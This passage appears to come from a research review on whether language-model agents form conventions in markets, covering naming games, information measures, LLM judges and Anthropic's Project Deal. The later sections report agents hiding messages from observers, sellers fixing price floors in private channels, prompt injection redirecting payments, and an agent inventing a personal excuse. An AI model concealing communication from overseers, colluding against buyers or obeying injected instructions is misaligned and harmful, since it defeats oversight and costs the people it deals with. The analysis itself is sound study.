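Researchers can relabel the options to distinguish agreement that agents reached through experience from a preference for a particular word. Ballestero and colleagues prove that if neither the names of the options nor the identities of the players affect anyone's choice, each player must choose completely at random. With ten options, two such players match 10 per cent of the time. Agents that match more often without any contact must be using the labels or some other cue.

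In a naming game, researchers could also give each agent private labels, so that the option one agent sees as M appears to another as Q. The software would translate each partner's choice into the agent's own labels before showing it. A shared bias towards M would then pull the agents towards different options, and they could converge only by learning from earlier rounds. This wouldn't fully answer Barrie and Törnberg's objection that models may be recalling the game from their training data, since a model could still recognise the game's structure.

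To test a pricing convention, researchers need to rescale the prices rather than rename them. If they multiply every cost and price limit by 1.37, an agent that splits the gap between cost and limit in half should still do so. An agent that tends to choose round numbers will probably settle at a different fraction of the gap.

Mixing models from different companies removes exact copies, but not everything the models share. Even without a reward, two different models in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues agreed far more often than two people did. Companies train their models on similar text, so a pattern that survives in a mixed market may still be a shared habit. When matching was rewarded, mixing reduced agreement from 72 to 53 per cent, so a pattern may also disappear from a mixed market because different models find it harder to coordinate.

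### How much the run tells us about the choice

Separate runs provide another test. If agents learn their choice from one another, early accidents should sometimes lead different runs to different results. A standard measure of this is the mutual information between the run and the choice:

*I*(*R*;*X*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*R*)

Here *X* is the final choice of a randomly drawn agent and *R* is the run it took part in. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents making each choice. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. *H*(*X*|*R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the run, so *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*R*) is the information the run gives about the choice.

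| Result of four runs | *H*(*X*) | *H*(*X*\|*R*) | *I*(*R*;*X*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two settle on A, two on B | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| All four settle on A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every run ends half A, half B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two end 75% A, two end 25% A | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 bits |

If two runs settle on A and two on B, the overall choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, but knowing the run removes all of it. If all four settle on A, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the measure is 0. It is also 0 if the agents choose at random and never agree.

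A value of 0 therefore doesn't rule out a convention, because under collective bias a population may reach the same result every time even though each agent's choice depends on whom it met. In the naming game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations split 26 to 14 between the two letters, which gives 0.93 bits. Llama 2 populations split 36 to 4, which gives 0.47 bits, and Llama 3.1 populations chose M all 40 times, which gives 0. Yet agents in all three gave up an established letter when enough of their partners used the other one. The measure ranks the models by how unpredictable their conventions were and doesn't capture how strongly the agents depended on one another.

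A high value can also mislead. Suppose the software shows every agent in one run a list that starts with A, and every agent in the next run a list that starts with B. Agents that always pick the first item will produce a value of 1 bit even if they have never interacted. Giving each agent its own list order, as Bin Tareaf did, prevents this.

Small samples also inflate the result. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) warns of this problem for information measures in general. If there are four runs of ten agents, and each agent chooses at random from ten names, some names will turn up more often in one run than in another by luck. The formula will then give about 0.6 bits on average, although the true value is 0. With two names, the error falls to about 0.06 bits. To estimate the error, a researcher can randomly reassign the agents to runs many times, recalculate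 the result each time, and see how far the real value exceeds the shuffled ones.

### Coordination among agents that do different things

In his own experiment, Riedl studied coordination that counting matching choices would miss. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. They can't exchange messages, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and everyone proposes 5, the sum is too low, but if everyone then proposes 15, it is too high. When all the agents react alike, the sum may keep swinging above and below the target, so some have to keep their numbers while others change theirs.

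Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that agents' actions carry jointly but not separately. In Lewis's example of a dropped telephone call, the call resumes only if exactly one party rings back. If each party independently rings back half the time, one party's action gives no information about whether the call resumes, but the two actions together determine it, so they jointly carry 1 bit. That bit comes from how telephones work and is not evidence of a convention. Once the original caller always rings back and the other party always waits, the synergy falls to 0 because the result no longer varies.

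Riedl's tests therefore need to do more than relate actions to an immediate result. They measure how well the current state predicts a later one. One of them uses the score

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the group's error and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts the next one better than the separate predictions from each agent's guess add up to. A negative score is harder to interpret, because agents that carry the same information push the score down even if synergy is present.

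For comparison, Riedl shuffled the records to break the link between agents and their identities. He also shifted the agents' sequences in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its timing with the rest. In the main experiment, which used 600 groups running on GPT-4.1, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from a test that combined all the groups and from scores corrected for small-sample bias, both of which gave strongly positive results.

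Different prompts produced different kinds of coordination. Some groups received only the rules, some also received a persona for each agent, and some received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Stable differences between agents were most common with that instruction. This was also the only condition in which three agents' guesses together predicted the group's later error better than the corrected baseline. The prompt supplied the personas and the idea of considering others, so part of this coordination was scripted. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to how often groups found the target, although groups that combined synergy with shared information did better.

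In a later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. A population that has settled on the letter M would therefore fail their criterion, although it meets most of the conditions for a convention. A custom that gives buyers and sellers different roles, such as one that sets who pays first, is a better candidate. Their definition concerns how information is spread across the parts of a system and does not address why people or agents keep to a practice, which is central to the definition of a convention.

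Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcomes or time intervals a researcher should use. Researchers have also proposed several rival formulas for synergy, and no formula can have all the properties they want. A full calculation is impractical with six or more agents, so Riedl's main tests used pairs, triplets or a single group score. Riedl and Rosas rank claims about a pattern by level. The lowest is detecting the pattern, where a match in a log would fall, followed by locating it, identifying its cause, and finally controlling and predicting it.

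### Changing what agents read

Researchers can strengthen the evidence for a convention by changing a message and rerunning the exchange. In one lamp sale, the seller asked for £66, the buyer wrote "brass desk lamp, 42", and the seller then quoted £54. A researcher could rerun the sale from the buyer's message with 52 in place of 42. If the seller treats the number as an offer and quotes the midpoint between it and the asking price, it should now quote £59. If it still quotes £54, the number didn't affect its price.

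To test how a message affects another agent, changing it is usually more informative than deleting it, because the agent may react to the silence. Researchers can also reword the message while keeping its meaning. If a seller gives the same quote for "42" and "I can pay forty-two pounds", it is responding to the meaning. If only "42" gets that quote, the exact form matters, as it would in a code the agents had developed between themselves.

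In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether strings of numbers could help GPT-4o agents coordinate. Two agents played standard games in which each chose to cooperate or defect. Depending on the condition, they exchanged messages in English, exchanged no messages, or were told to communicate using only numbers. In one control, the agents produced numbers without being told to communicate. In another, outside software inserted random numbers.

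Buscemi and colleagues measured the entropy of the numbers on a scale where 1 is completely random. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary decimal numbers scored 0.39 when the agents had to communicate with them, 0.96 when the numbers had no such purpose, and 0.98 when the software supplied them. The researchers interpret the low score as a sign of structured signalling. Clear structure appeared only when the prompt told agents to communicate.

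Messages can have structure without carrying much meaning. In a game where mutual cooperation earned 5 points, the number 5 made up 65 per cent of the symbols in single rounds and 83 per cent in repeated play. A sender that almost always writes 5 can tell its partner very little, since a message can't carry more information than its entropy. Both agents also knew the payoffs, so they may have copied the number from the prompt.

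Exchanging decimal numbers had a modest effect on behaviour. Over ten rounds, cooperation among agents using decimal numbers had a correlation of 0.49 with cooperation among agents using English, compared with 0.44 for agents that exchanged no messages. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that much of the behaviour came from the game itself. They did not replace one run's meaningful numbers with those from another run, which would have directly tested whether the receiver used them.

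A message may change its receiver's behaviour because it gives information or an instruction, not because it is part of a convention. To test whether agents are acting on expectations about what others will do, researchers have to change the evidence about what others do. The committed minorities in the naming game did this by playing the other letter. Fish and colleagues did something close to it when they replaced sentences about price wars in a seller's plan.

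### Strategies written as code

Language-model agents are hard to test exhaustively because every response costs money and may vary. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided these problems by having models describe strategies in words before play and then translate them into Python programs, which made every later decision. Three models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, half with instructions to favour the group and half with instructions to favour themselves.

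In one public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally among all players. With four players, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor, but each player ends up with 2 if everyone contributes, compared with 1 if nobody does.

The researchers tested every program against every possible history in a four-player, seven-round version. With three opponents, the number who contribute in a round can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are

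1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,461

histories that a player could face before one of its decisions. Its rates of cooperation across all of them form what Willis and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. A program that always contributes has the same rate everywhere, which marks it as a fixed habit. One that contributes only after others have done so has a different pattern, and a reader can find the condition in its code.

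Small differences in the conditions for contributing matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's group-minded strategies for the public goods game were closest to the rule "contribute only if all three others did last round". Those written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to a rule that required only one other contributor. A single holdout makes agents stop contributing under the stricter rule but not under the looser one.

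The method lets researchers check before deployment whether and how an agent responds to others. But each program's rules are fixed once the model has written them, so the program can adopt a new custom only if its code already allows for one. The games had two actions and no messages, so researchers could not observe invented message formats or most aspects of bargaining. A model that writes a cautious strategy might also behave differently if it made each decision live.

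Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and instructions of more successful users. When the agents played in groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with self-interested agents, depending on the game. Selfishness spread because users replaced their agents. An observer might see it as a norm among the agents, and a log of only the agents' moves would not show the cause.

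### When a model does the judging

Experiments can produce far more text than people can read, so researchers often have a language model classify it. Even a seemingly minor step, such as merging different versions of the same answer, can introduce errors. Ballestero and colleagues used GPT-5 for this step. If 25 agents write "New York" and 25 write "NYC", their pairwise agreement rate is 49 per cent if the model treats these as different answers and 100 per cent if it merges them.

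Rare events are especially hard to count. If 50 of 1,000 dialogues contain a real price agreement, a judge that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other dialogues will report 45 true cases and 95 false ones. About two thirds of its reports will be wrong, even though it classifies 90 per cent of the dialogues correctly.

If people check a random sample, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the total:

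true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the correct share. The correction doesn't identify which of the 140 dialogues were flagged correctly, and it fails if the error rates differ between the groups a study compares. For instance, a judge may detect collusion more reliably in one model's writing style than in another's. Such a difference could account for some of the gap between models in the auction experiment where o3 scored games for illegal conduct.

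A judge can also share the habits of the agents it reads, and may mistake their talk of compromise for actual compromise in a case like the failed sale of the Rolex. Where possible, researchers should calculate the result from prices and payments and use a judge only for what those can't show. Simple software makes mistakes too. Albayaydh and Zhao's program, for example, missed some agreements.

### Sorting patterns by cause

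After these tests, a researcher can usually assign a pattern to one of four causes, or at least rule some out.

| Cause | In agents without contact | When partners start behaving differently |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Doesn't recur reliably in new runs | Gives no reason to expect a particular response |
| Individual habit | Appears at about the same rate | Continues |
| Convention | Is weaker, absent or different | Weakens once enough partners change |
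| Explicit agreement | Is absent, unless the agents would have done the same anyway | May continue until the agents renegotiate or break it |

An explicit agreement also leaves a proposal and an acceptance in the log, if the log covers every channel. The causes can combine, as when agents start with a weak habit, turn it into a convention by interacting, and later write it down as a rule. The agents that chose the number 1 when matching was rewarded are harder to classify, because they seem to have reasoned about an unseen partner without any shared history. Their choice fits Schelling's idea of an obvious meeting point better than it fits a custom learned in a market.

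Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents' decisions can become correlated only if information reaches both, but that this information can come from a common cause instead of a message between them. Training on the same text is one such cause. A correlation between sellers' prices could therefore come from habit, convention or agreement.

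### Open and hidden coordination

Patterns with the same cause can be easy or hard for outsiders to see. Agora's agents published their formats for anyone to read. If agents agree on a price floor in a private channel, outsiders see only the prices, and a buyer may have no way to tell the floor from a rise in costs.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from humans'. For example, a price on a public board is both an offer to customers and information for rivals. Whether it is also a message depends on how the rivals use it.

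Hidden signalling means that agents conceal information in messages that look ordinary to an observer. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, instructed to do this, passed secrets to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time. That shows some ability to conceal a message under instructions, but not that trading agents do so of their own accord. The number strings in *When Numbers Start Talking*, which the paper calls covert, are a weaker case because the agents were instructed to send them and anyone reading the log could see that they were communicating.

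*Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, a framework published on the research archive Zenodo in 2026, separates hidden messages from convention formation, strategic ambiguity and deceptive coordination. It proposes looking for four signs:

- messages that carry information about an agent's private state
- behaviour that changes when someone rewords a message without altering its meaning
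- messages that the agents understand better than outsiders do
- coordination that goes beyond what the agents have openly promised

The framework is a proposal with an experimental plan but no results. Its signs could also appear when agents are hiding nothing. The lamp buyer's "42" could puzzle an outsider and fail when reworded, even though the buyer was making an honest offer in the only field available. A seller that openly states its lowest price gives away private information without hiding anything. To show concealment, researchers would need evidence that the agents had a plainer way to communicate and avoided it when someone was watching.

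### Who gains

Classifying a pattern by its cause doesn't show whether it is harmful. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether we want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate when they should. In collusion, they cooperate when they should compete.

In one example of miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, so that one moved right and the other left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the training. Either rule would have worked if both drivers had followed it. These conventions came from the training and did not emerge between the agents, but agents from two markets that had developed different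 payment customs could face the same problem.

This scheme leaves out patterns that do no harm, because Hammond and colleagues set out to study risks. Placing earlier cases by cause, visibility and benefit gives a fuller picture:

| Pattern | Most likely cause | What an outsider can see | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared branch name | Habit | The names | Nobody |
| Letter M in the naming game | Convention | Every choice | All the agents equally |
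| Agora's weather format | Explicit agreement | The published document | Both agents, through lower costs |
| Price floors in Anthropic's pricing game | Explicit agreement | Prices, but not the private messages | Sellers, if they keep to the floors |
| High prices between two GPT-4 sellers | Unresolved | Prices | Sellers |

The last two patterns differ in their causes or the evidence for them, but both would harm buyers. The demand formula in the market that Fish and colleagues simulated can be used to estimate that harm. If both sellers moved from the competitive price of $1.47 to the monopoly price of $1.92, together they would gain about 23 a period. Their customers would lose about 39, partly by paying more and partly by not buying at all. That loss would be the same whether the sellers had agreed on the price, feared a price war or never tried a lower one.

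## Whether the behaviour carries over to other models and real markets

When two GPT-4 sellers kept their prices up in an experiment, a formula simulated the customers, so no real buyer lost money. Real buyers would lose money only if agents behaved the same way outside the experiment. They might not, because companies may use other models or prompts, and the agents may deal with people, faulty goods, or strangers who intend to cheat.

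### Four kinds of transfer

A result can carry over in one of these respects and fail in another, so each kind of transfer needs its own evidence.

| Transfer to | What could change the result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Other models and prompts | Habits from training, and the effect of wording | The same market rerun with other models, mixtures of models and reworded prompts |
| Human behaviour | Agents may sound like people but reach different outcomes | People playing the same game, and a comparison of how often each outcome occurs |
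| Real goods and money | Owners' own tastes and price limits, faulty goods, payment and delivery | Trades that people carry out, with records of what they paid and whether they were satisfied |
| Open markets | Strangers, businesses seeking profit, fraud, traders that come and go | Records from markets that researchers don't control, or tests with adversaries that adapt |

In the naming game, the tendency to agree carried over to other models better than the preference for the letter M did. A company could therefore learn from markets run with other models that its own agents may form a pricing convention, but it would probably have to test those agents to find out which one.

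### The same products, different choices

Replacing the model in the simulated town changed every outcome the researchers compared. A test with real products found large differences even between models from one company. In October 2026 Shopify, which provides software for online shops, opened a connection that lets agents search its catalogue of over a billion products, fill a cart and pay. In the test, described in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, the tester saved the first 20 products from each catalogue search, then repeatedly asked each of three Anthropic models to choose one. The models saw the price, the reviews and a short description of each product, and usually knew nothing about the shopper beyond the search words.

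The three models did not all favour the same product in any of six searches. For "coffee beans", Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50. By the matching formula used earlier for isolated agents, two copies of Opus 5 would choose the same coffee about 92 per cent of the time. The model made each choice in a fresh call with no memory of the others, so the agreement came from its habit of choosing the same product. The reason it gave, that a medium roast is a safe choice for a shopper with no stated preferences, does not depend on what other agents choose.

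Suppose a shopping service sends 1,000 of these coffee orders a day through Sonnet 5, then switches to Opus 5. At the rate in the test, about 960 orders a day would then go to the medium roast. Its roaster might think that buyers had formed a new custom, although each agent would have made the same choice alone. But nobody bought anything in the test, and an owner's budget and tastes could reduce the effect of the model's own preferences.

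### Solving a negotiation and sampling human behaviour

An agent that trades for its owner doesn't need to bargain as a person would, but researchers also use language-model agents to stand in for people. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which officials could test a tax reform or regulation before introducing it. If the simulated households and firms developed a custom that real ones wouldn't, the officials could misjudge the policy.

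Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes between using a model in a negotiation as a solver, which looks for the best move, and as a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people plausibly do, including hesitating, conceding late and accepting imperfect deals. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A solver that maximises only its own money accepts any positive amount. People reject about 16 per cent of offers on average, so a good sampler should reject a similar share over many games.

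Andric tested models as samplers in three negotiations over regulation, two about limits on banks' trading and one about who would lose power first in an electricity emergency. Five agents took up to 15 turns in total. On each turn, an agent saw its private goals and the last five public moves, then chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and gave a short explanation. A public authority would decide anything still unresolved at the end.

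A fixed program classified the endings. It recorded a compromise if at least two parties kept conceding in the closing turns, and a consensus if nearly every closing move was supportive. Otherwise, it counted the negotiation as ending without agreement. Andric ran each negotiation 15 times in each condition with four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

| Condition | Negotiations | Agreements |
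|---|---|---|
| No private notes or reasoning | 180 | 1 |
| The model's built-in reasoning switched on | 135 | 0 |
| Private notes that the agent writes about the negotiation | 180 | 141 |

GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so the second row has fewer runs. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on every turn of every negotiation. In the electricity scenario, all 15 DeepSeek V3.2 runs ended without agreement, even though the agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of them and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves.

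Andric calls this diversity without fidelity. A researcher who checked only whether the agents varied their moves would have approved DeepSeek, because measures of variety such as entropy don't measure how a negotiation ends. If the true failure rate were 80 per cent, the chance of 15 failures in a row would be only about 3.5 per cent (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). For comparison, American agencies that negotiate real rules with the affected parties reach full consensus in about a third of cases.

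The private notes had five headings: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. Most of the tests of why the notes worked used Gemini. Agents did not reach agreement when they were instead given more room to write, free private reflection, notes on general topics, or a ready-made summary of which parties had softened their positions and how many turns remained. But in the naming game, a record supplied by the software was enough for agents to agree, so the kind of memory agents need seems to depend on the task.

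With the notes, nearly all the agreements were compromises, which Andric also considers unlike the human record. A small change to the prompt had moved the agents from one implausible extreme to the other, so their behaviour may not carry over to other prompts or to people.

Since the authority would settle everything at no cost to the parties, refusing to concede may have been sensible. Andric answers this objection with simple programs that followed bargaining strategies from the literature. Programs that conceded more as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that never conceded, or conceded only after someone else had, reached no agreements. These runs show that agreement was possible, but not that holding out was a mistake, because the parties had no payoffs from which to calculate the best strategy.

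The programs that waited for another to concede each responded to what the others did, which is part of the definition of a convention, but none conceded first. Agents can therefore depend on one another's behaviour without developing a workable convention.

No people took part in these negotiations, so Andric can show that the agents' results are implausible but can't measure how much they differ from human results. Other studies compare agents with people directly. Agents in the simulated town spent far less of a cash gift than people usually do, and on Ballestero and colleagues' open questions, people matched one another far less often than copies of a model did. A custom that forms quickly among copies of one model may therefore take much longer to form among people, or may never form.

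### Real belongings in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which language-model agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees on the company's Slack. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend.

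Software then picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no preset protocol, and couldn't consult their owners. Afterwards, the employees met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and the participants didn't know which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 a deal, from more than 500 listed items.

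Project Deal provides evidence about bargaining over real goods, but not about conventions of payment. Unlike invented goods, the goods in this market had real owners with their own price limits and tastes. But the agents never handled any money. Anthropic paid each participant the $100 as a gift card after the experiment, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Unlike the lamp's buyer and seller, the agents therefore didn't have to settle whether to pay before or after delivery.

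### The stronger model and the aggressive instructions

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how the model and the owner's instructions affected the results. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| | Estimated difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5 instead of Haiku 4.5** | | |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
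| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Aggressive instructions** | | |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Price paid when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The stronger model's effects on price are large for this market, where the median price was $12. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

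When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more than Opus buyers. Across all deals with Opus sellers, Haiku buyers paid an average of $24.18 and Opus buyers $18.63, but that $5.55 gap overstates Haiku's disadvantage because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

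This null result is weaker than it looks. The estimate for aggressive buyers is so imprecise that they could have saved about $3 an item, more than buyers saved by having Opus. Anthropic assigned models at random in the mixed markets, but people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. In AgenticPay, where the researchers assigned the personalities, changing one line of description had a large effect on the score. Anthropic notes that its finding is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

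People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If owners can't tell they are getting worse deals, they won't correct their agents, so a custom that consistently favoured one side could last even though the other side could change it.

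### The sale of a bicycle

One sale in Project Deal resembles the haggling in the simulated markets. An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle and had asked for his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent announced it had up to $100 to spend. His colleague Celine's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs and asked for $75. Both agents ran on Opus 4.5.

Rowan's agent, the buyer, proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", but it had not made an earlier offer. It would have had to start at $35 for $55 to be halfway. Celine's agent then suggested splitting the difference at $65, the midpoint between $75 and $55, and Rowan's agent accepted.

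In one short exchange, the buyer used the language of compromise for an opening offer and the seller used it for a real compromise. The buyer's use resembles the empty talk of compromise in AgenticPay's failed sale of a Rolex, while the seller's fits other agents' habit of splitting the difference. The sale also shows that talk of fairness need not cost the other side anything, since the seller could have held out for more after learning that the buyer had $100.

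No preset protocol required the agents to split the difference, but it is less clear whether either agent did so because it expected the other to. Another exchange in the same experiment suggests that the agents were drawing on what they had learned from people's writing. While arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person on the internet. If so, the agents could easily have been imitating the way people haggle as well.

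When Haiku represented the seller, the same bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38. A custom of splitting the difference could produce either price, depending on the two sides' opening offers.

Project Deal's four markets produced 782 deals, which allow a better test than a single bicycle deal. Researchers could count how many closed at the midpoint of the last two offers and compare that with the count when the bids are shuffled. They could also compare the two all-Opus markets, which had the same people and goods. If each market developed its own way of haggling, that would be evidence of a custom that formed during trading.

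### A book swap with many reruns

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched, haggled and made deals for them on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their owners' tastes. When the books were compared in pairs, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but an agent choosing between two such books would still pick the one its owner liked less about four times in ten.

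According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. The same problem arose in Project Deal, where an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A simulated market with invented preferences hides this problem because the prompt tells each agent exactly what its owner wants. Agents could therefore follow a convention perfectly and make deals that look efficient by the values in their prompts, while exchanging goods that nobody wanted.

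Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. The reruns prevent one unusual day of trading from deciding the comparison, but they don't add independent groups of people, because the owners and their books stay the same.

Both experiments used Claude agents working for Anthropic's staff, so their matching results are limited evidence about other companies' models. Liang and Xu provide better evidence because they had flagship models from three companies negotiate, although the goods were invented. These studies suggest that a bargaining habit is more likely to change when a company replaces its model than when an owner asks for a tougher or friendlier style.

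### What colleagues can't show

Colleagues have reasons outside the market to treat each other well. One participant in Project Deal, Mark, told Claude that he wanted his co-workers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. An agent with that instruction might split the difference to protect its owner's reputation, but the same agent could bargain differently on behalf of a used-car dealer.

Future dealings also keep people honest. Suppose a seller can gain *g* by hiding a fault, after which the buyer will never deal with that seller again. Let *v* be the seller's profit on each later deal, and *q* the chance, after each deal, that the two will make another. Ignoring any cost of waiting, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

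*qv* / (1 − *q*) ≥ *g*, which simplifies to *q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *v*)

If hiding a fault in a bicycle gains the seller $20 and each later deal is worth $5, the chance *q* of meeting again after each deal must be at least 0.8 for honesty to be worthwhile. Two colleagues may well trade that often, and a cheated colleague can also retaliate in other ways. For strangers with an even chance of meeting again, later deals are worth only $5 in total, so the seller gains by cheating. A custom of trusting descriptions could therefore survive in an office but collapse in an open market, unless reviews or refunds replaced the threat of losing a regular partner.

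The participants in Project Deal had also volunteered, were spending money Anthropic had given them, and did not depend on the market for a living. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game had to maximise profit, and they agreed on price floors. Employees selling unwanted belongings have little reason to collude on prices. Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and expects that companies' agents may face very different incentives.

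Some businesses will probably design their listings to attract agents, as they now do to attract people. Others may try prompt injection, which redirected payments in Magentic Marketplace.

Researchers could test whether a convention survives in these conditions by taking a market where agents have already settled on one and adding sellers that exploit it for profit. For example, if buyers usually split the difference, the new sellers could double their asking prices. Buyers that kept splitting the difference would overpay. Only bidding lower or going elsewhere would show that the buyers could protect themselves from such sellers.

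### The boundary between agent and human markets

How agents' conventions affect people depends partly on how closely the agents' markets are connected to the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. They call a sandbox permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa. They also distinguish sandboxes that people built on purpose from those that arose as more people used agents.

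| | Mostly sealed off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Built on purpose | The simulated town, and three of Project Deal's four markets | Project Deal's real market |
| Arises by itself | Possible if people and agents find it hard to trade with each other | Agents trading in existing markets |

Project Deal is unusual because it ran the same market with and without a real exchange of goods. Three of its four markets only produced data, but in the fourth people received actual items, so a bad deal could leave someone with the wrong snowboard.

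Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and permeable agent economy to arise by default. No single company or government controls how permeable it is, because that depends on what all of them do. A fully sealed market would be useless to its owners, since agents have to buy things that people want. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They worry that a crisis among agents could spread, and point to the flash crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading programs.

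A custom that may be harmless between agents could also carry over to markets that include people. The lamp's seller listed it at £66 and accepted £54 from an agent that knew how to haggle. If sellers began padding their listings because they expected agents to bargain, a person who paid the listed price would pay £12 more than the agent did, even though nobody had set out to exploit that person.

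People can also change the agents' customs. Shoppers who treat every listed price as final would act somewhat like the committed minority in the naming game. If there were enough of them, sellers would lose sales by padding their prices and might stop. The naming-game thresholds varied too widely for us to estimate how many shoppers this would take. How much each group buys would matter too, since a seller may care more about one large customer than about 50 small ones.

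Tomašev and colleagues are also concerned about agents of unequal ability. They cite earlier work in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, as Opus did in Project Deal, and expect the gap to grow if agents negotiate constantly. A gap of $2.45 per purchase would cost a person $245 over 100 purchases, and Project Deal suggests that the person might not notice.

### Payments outside the laboratory

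Shopify's connection and the payment protocols x402 and AP2 already make it technically possible for agents to buy real goods from strangers. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys how trading rules have developed from floor trading to markets for AI agents, and identifies allocation as the layer missing from agent commerce. Agents have standards for finding and paying a seller, but not for deciding who gets a scarce good. If two agents want the last room in a hotel, they could decide who gets it by price, order of arrival or some custom of their own.

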